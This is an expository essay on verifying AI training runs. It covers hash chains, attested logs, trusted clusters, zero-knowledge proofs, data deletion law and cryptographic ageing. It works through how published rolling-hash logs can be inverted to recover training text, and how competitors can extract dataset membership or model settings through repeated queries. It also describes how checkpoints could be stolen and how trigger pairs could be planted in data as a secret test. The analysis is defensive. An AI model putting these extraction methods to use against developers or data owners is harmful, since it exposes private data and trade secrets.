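Reinforcement learning, like other fine-tuning, starts from weights that an earlier run produced. This conflicts with Shavit's proposed rule that every run begin from random weights, which is meant to stop developers from reporting one long run as several short ones. Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ operations, and a developer reports three runs of $4 \times 10^{24}$, each starting where the last one ended. Each run is within the limit, but together they exceed it by 20%.

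For fine-tuned models, the verifier can instead require that the starting weights have the same hash as the final weights of a verified parent run, and add up the computation over the whole chain. The first run in the chain still has to start from random weights, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call pre-training the "root of trust".

Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, is easier to hide. The new model can start from random weights, so the chain of hashes doesn't lead to the existing model. The developer has to record which model generated which training text, and a verifier who has that model's weights can check a sample of the text with a method like TOPLOC. If the text came from another company's chatbot, the verifier would need that company's help.

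If a developer merges models by averaging their weights, a verifier can easily repeat the calculation, but also needs a transcript for each of the merged models. The verifier needs transcripts for any reference models, reward models and grader models too, so checking a single product may require transcripts from several companies.

Some of those transcripts may be unavailable. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-2's weights, code and data, but trained it starting from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba released QwQ-32B's weights but not its training data, so an outsider can't trace INTELLECT-2's training back past QwQ-32B.

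## What does each way of checking still reveal?

A developer is more likely to keep and submit a transcript if checking it reveals little. But every method of checking reveals something and requires the developer to trust someone.

| Way of checking | What the verifier learns | What the public learns | Whom the developer must trust | What happens if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure to a trusted auditor | The data, weights and code | Whatever the auditor publishes | The auditor's staff and computer security | The whole transcript can leak |
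| Trusted cluster | Pass or fail, hashes, and perhaps the distances between checkpoints | The verdict, if the verifier publishes it | The cluster's hardware, programs and guards | The loaded files can leak, including complete copies of the model |
| Attested logger | Whether the log is valid and which texts it covers, plus the starting and final weights in the version tested so far | The log, with its step count, batch sizes and rough model size | The people who wrote the logger | The logger can send out data and weights during training |
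| Zero-knowledge proof | That the proven statement is true, and often the number of layers | The same, if the developer publishes the proof | The designers of the proof system and its software | A flaw can expose some of the hidden data |

Full disclosure needs the least technology, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable check. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) studies audits of models that several parties train on confidential data, such as banks that pool customer records. It points out that a party can hand altered files even to an auditor everyone trusts, so the parties still need commitments. The paper's own system, Arc, replaces the auditor with several computers that jointly carry out the audit on data none of them can read. At least one of the computers has to be honest. Arc keeps everything secret except what people can infer from the audit's results,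 which can be a great deal if they have enough results.

### Counting the hashes

If a developer publishes a hash chain with one value per step, the hashes hide the contents of the files, but anyone can count the steps and see how long each one took. A Merkle proof for a single batch reveals less. A proof with 21 hashes shows only that the run had between about 1 million and 2.1 million batches.

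The attested log that Liu and Sharma designed reveals more. It starts with a timestamp, and a reader can get the batch size by counting the token hashes in each entry. Its length also grows with the number of weights. If Meta had published such a log for Llama 3.1 405B, a competitor could have seen that Meta processed 16 million tokens every six seconds and estimated that the model had 400 billion weights. The competitor could then have calculated that Meta was doing about $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. At 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, that means about 16,000 chips, close to the true number. Gaps in the log would also show when training had broken down.

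A regulator that enforces a limit on computing power needs most of these numbers anyway, so the developer can send the regulator the full chain and publish only one hash a day.

Under Shavit's plan, the verifier may also need the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, and could use them to guess when the developer lowered the learning rate. Shavit suggests a zero-knowledge proof that two hashed checkpoints lie a given distance apart, which would hide the weights but still reveal the distance.

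### Reading the text from its hashes

The log's hashes of short runs of tokens could expose the training text itself. Take the tokens 5, 2, 7, 4 again, with runs of three and a base of 10. Before the division by a prime, the two runs give 527 and 274. Multiplying the first number by 10 and subtracting it from the second gives

$$274 - 10 \cdot 527 = -4{,}996 = 4 - 5 \cdot 1{,}000$$

The middle tokens have cancelled out, leaving the first token, 5, and the last, 4. For runs of $L$ tokens $d_r, d_{r+1}, \dots$ with base $a$ and prime $p$, the hashes $H_r$ of neighbouring runs satisfy

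$$H_{r+1} - a H_r \equiv d_{r+L} - d_r\, a^L \pmod p$$

A reader can try each of the about 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary as $d_r$ and check whether the equation then gives a valid token for $d_{r+L}$. With a large prime, almost always only one pair fits. If the batch is at least twice as long as a run, this recovers every token in the batch.

The attack works if the log contains the hashes in the form the paper defines and the base and prime are public, as they must be for outsiders to search the log for a text. Hashing each value again with a secure function would prevent the subtraction. But a reader who knew the start of a passage could still guess the next token, check its hash against the log, and repeat. A log that anyone can search therefore protects unpublished text poorly.

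It protects the weights much better. The log records one weight for each replayed update. If 1% of the updates were replayed in a run as long as Llama's, the log would expose about 11,500 of 405 billion weights.

### Many small answers

A developer could keep the log private and answer questions about its data, either in a trusted cluster or with zero-knowledge proofs. But a competitor with a list of a million documents could ask whether each one was used, and so learn which of them are in the developer's dataset. Asking about groups takes fewer questions. If the developer used 20 of the million documents, the competitor can ask whether any of them is in the first half of the list, then repeat the process on a half that contains one. It finds one document in 20 questions and all of them in about 400.

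Totals can also reveal the presence of a single document. If 5,214 documents contain medical records, and 5,213 remain after excluding a certain clinic's website, the developer used one such document from that website.

A verifier who can choose the test program can learn even more from pass-or-fail answers. They could write a program that passes if the model has more than 128 layers, then one for more than 64, and so on. Eight answers are enough to find any number of layers up to 256. Copying Llama's weights this way would take about 6.5 trillion answers, one for each bit. Pass-or-fail answers therefore protect the weights far better than they protect settings such as the number of layers.

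A developer can reveal less by restricting who may ask. Lycklama and colleagues let people request audits only of predictions the system has made. Similarly, a developer could answer questions about a document only if they come from its owner. It could also cap the number of questions, but this makes the answers less useful. A newspaper that may ask about 1,000 of its million articles can estimate the share the developer used to within about three percentage points, but it learns nothing definite about the other 999,000. Because askers can pool their answers, a cap works only if it limits the total number of questions from all askers, and the first few may then use it up.

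The developer can also add random errors to its answers. Differential privacy, the usual measure of how well this works, limits how much one document can affect the answers. Adding or removing the document may change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means more protection. For a yes-or-no question about a single document, the developer can tell the truth with probability

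$$P = \frac{e^\epsilon}{1 + e^\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, 73% of the answers are true. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, only 52.5% are, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Making 99% of them true requires $\epsilon = 4.6$, which leaves little protection. The developer also has to store each answer and give the same one if the question is repeated, because otherwise the asker can average out the errors by asking many times.

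The noise affects totals less. If the developer answers 100 counting questions with a combined $\epsilon$ of 1, each count is typically off by about 141 documents, which hardly matters when the count is in the millions.

This kind of noise protects the people in the data better than it protects the developer's trade secrets. A competitor who asks about a million articles and gets 73% true answers can't be sure about any one article, but can correct for the known error rate, calculate the share the developer used to within about 0.2 percentage points, and so learn the mix of sources. A newspaper that wants to sue over a particular article gets nothing it could use in court.

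### What checkpoints give away

Two neighbouring checkpoints can reveal the data used between them. A simple layer multiplies each input by a weight, then adds a number called the bias. The gradient for a weight equals the gradient for the bias times the input. Suppose an update on a single example, with the basic training rule, moves the bias by 0.02 and two weights by 0.01 and 0.06. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives the inputs, 0.5 and 3. Someone with both checkpoints can do this without knowing the learning rate.

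This is much harder with real checkpoints, because each batch mixes thousands of sequences and the Adam optimiser changes the size of the updates. The difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart mixes even more sequences. But the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues works on checkpoints that far apart, and someone who stole them could use it to find out whether the developer trained on an undeclared document.

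Checkpoints are also worth stealing as models. A transcript of Llama's run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps contains about 1,150 versions of the model, and those from the last weeks are nearly as good as the final one. A thief needs only one of them and can leave out the optimiser state, which leaves 810 GB to copy. Pre-training checkpoints also predate any training to refuse dangerous requests.

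The developer could encrypt old checkpoints, store them offline and split the key with the verifier, so that neither can open them alone. If either side lost its part of the key, nobody could replay the run.

### Secret tests against vetted programs

The verifier has good reason to keep its tests secret, as Shavit argues from the example of nuclear inspectors. The invented checkpoints in Choi and colleagues' experiments passed the distance test because the researchers had designed them with that test in mind. Lycklama and colleagues add that checks chosen in advance cover only known problems, but people often recognise a model's faults after it is in use.

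The developer has an equally good reason to read any program that accesses its weights. A hidden program could leak settings through its results or the time it takes to produce them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore describes protected chips that run only code both sides have approved.

Liu and Sharma's scrambled logger is at the other extreme, because the developer isn't supposed to be able to read its code. By default, the developer's machines also stream the log to the verifier during training. Academic researchers may accept this, but a company with a model worth billions would be unwise to run unreadable code next to its weights on machines with an outside connection.

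In most cases the verifier can publish the program and keep only its inputs secret. For example, both sides might approve a program that measures the model's average loss on 1,000 texts and reports whether it is below a threshold. The verifier commits to the texts and the threshold, and the developer commits to the checkpoint. The verifier then loads the texts into the cluster, too late for the developer to prepare for them. The program always takes the same time and returns one bit, so the verifier can't use it to read the weights.

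This doesn't help if the method itself has to stay secret. In that case, a neutral expert could read the program for the developer, or the cluster could run the program and withhold the verdict until the developer has read the code. The second option would reveal the secret after one use, so the verifier would probably save such tests for serious suspicions. Shavit also notes that, in the history of arms control, the strictest verification measures could make states less likely to comply. If a verifier insists on unlimited secret tests, developers may refuse to be tested at all.

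### Keep it or delete it?

A developer that keeps its transcript can settle a dispute years after training by replaying the run. OpenAI gave up this option for GPT-3 when it deleted the two book collections used to train it. Keeping the transcript for a long time also lets a verifier apply tests invented after the run ended.

The first argument for deletion is that text from the web contains names, addresses and medical details of people who have never dealt with the developer. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or that the law requires it to keep. But the EU's AI Act requires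 documentation, not transcripts, so a developer can't cite it as a legal duty to keep all its training text.

Deleting the text may not be enough. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators can order a developer to erase a dataset or even the model. Old checkpoints could therefore contain personal data too. Hashes could as well, because the board's predecessor treated hashing in a 2014 opinion as disguising personal data without making it anonymous.

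Deleting a few documents can make much of a transcript impossible to replay exactly. The Merkle tree stays valid, since the developer can delete a document and keep its hash, but nobody can exactly replay the segment that contained it. If 1,000 people each have one document deleted, and the documents are spread randomly across Llama's 975 segments, about 64% of the segments lose at least one. With 9,750 shorter segments, about 10% do. A replay that allows small differences in the weights would probably still pass, because one document in 16 billion tokens changes the weights very little, but a check that compares hashes of the weights would fail.

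Lawsuits give developers reasons both to delete training data and to keep it. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay \$1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. A developer that stores its complete training data for auditors is also storing evidence that plaintiffs could use. But deleting the data can be unlawful once a lawsuit is likely. In May 2025, the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve chatbot conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order ended that September.

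A law could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period and allowing them to be used only for verification. The verifier would replay a random sample soon after the run and sign the results, and the developer would delete the text when the period ended. The signed results would remain, but they would cover only what the verifier had thought to check.

### When the cryptography gets old

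A developer can delete a checkpoint, but it can't recall a hash or proof that others have copied. Some of those copies will probably still exist after the cryptography they depend on has been broken.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA didn't say which systems were affected. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed a faster move to encryption that resists quantum computers.

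Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The discovery is separate from a quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November, which concerns structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new quantum-resistant standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that Anthropic's attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are themselves impractical, but the panel expects it to improve. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to speed up the switch to them.

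If the commitment to a transcript is broken, it matters whether the break exposes old secrets or only allows new forgeries. No commitment can rule out both forever. If only one file fits the published value, someone with unlimited computing power can find it. If several files fit, a developer with that much computing power can present a false one.

| What others have copied | If someone breaks the mathematics behind it |
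|---|---|
| Hash of a document without a salt | Anyone who has the document can test for it even without a break |
| Hash of a document with a long random salt | The document stays hidden, but the developer may be able to present a false one |
| Pedersen commitment, used in some proof systems | The value stays hidden, but the developer can present any other value |
| Zero-knowledge proof with perfect or statistical hiding | The data stay hidden, but a forger can prove false statements |
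| Zero-knowledge proof with only computational hiding | The data may come to light |
| Files sent over an encrypted connection | An eavesdropper who recorded them can read them |
| Signed log entries | Nothing new comes to light, but a forger can sign false entries |

How much a published hash reveals about a document depends on the length of the salt. Suppose the hash and the salt both have 256 bits, and the hash function behaves like a random one. Any wrong document then has a 63% chance of producing the published hash with some salt, so even an attacker who could try every salt would rule out only about a third of the wrong documents. With a 512-bit salt, practically every document can produce the published hash, so the hash reveals almost nothing. Storing a 512-bit salt for each of Llama's 1.9 billion sequences would take about 120 GB. The salts have to be truly random, because if they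 were generated from a short seed, an attacker could try every possible seed.

Forgery is easier to prevent than exposure. To prevent it, the developer can hash its commitments again with a newer hash function before the old one fails, and have a third party timestamp the result. CIRG recommends systems whose cryptography can be replaced quickly, and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is now changing faster than organisations are used to.

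If an eavesdropper records an encrypted file and the encryption later fails, nothing can protect the file. Transfers to a trusted cluster are therefore the greatest risk in the table, because they contain the weights and data themselves. Guards could instead carry the weights and data there on disks.

### What data owners would want

These protections mostly serve the developer, but the people who wrote the training text may want more disclosure. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue that these writers have no effective way to refuse the use of their work or to share in the profits. Many of the largest training datasets are secret, and even someone who could withhold their own writing would have no bargaining power, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a model.

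Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust, whose trustees would manage training data on the public's behalf. The trust would scrape the internet and license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Those developers would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check this by replaying parts of their transcripts. It could do this in secret on its own premises or hire outside verifiers who are legally bound to secrecy.

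The trust would also use a secret test that doesn't require a program on the developer's machines. It would plant pairs of unusual inputs and answers in the data before handing the data over. A model trained on the data should give the planted answers. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption for a chosen image. They don't know whether anyone can make such pairs hard to find, easy to learn in one pass and harmless to the model. The pairs also can't reveal whether the developer added other data, so the trust would still need the checkpoints.

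A trust would remove some of the conflicts over disclosure. The verifier would already have the declared data, so the developer would have to protect only its weights, code and settings. A newspaper could ask the trust about its articles, and people could send their erasure requests to one place, though developers would have to delete their copies too. But the trust would be a tempting target because it would hold an enormous dataset and have access to many developers' checkpoints. Chan and colleagues also worry about political pressure. A government might want the data to train a model for its intelligence services, and a trust that depended on public money could find it hard to refuse.
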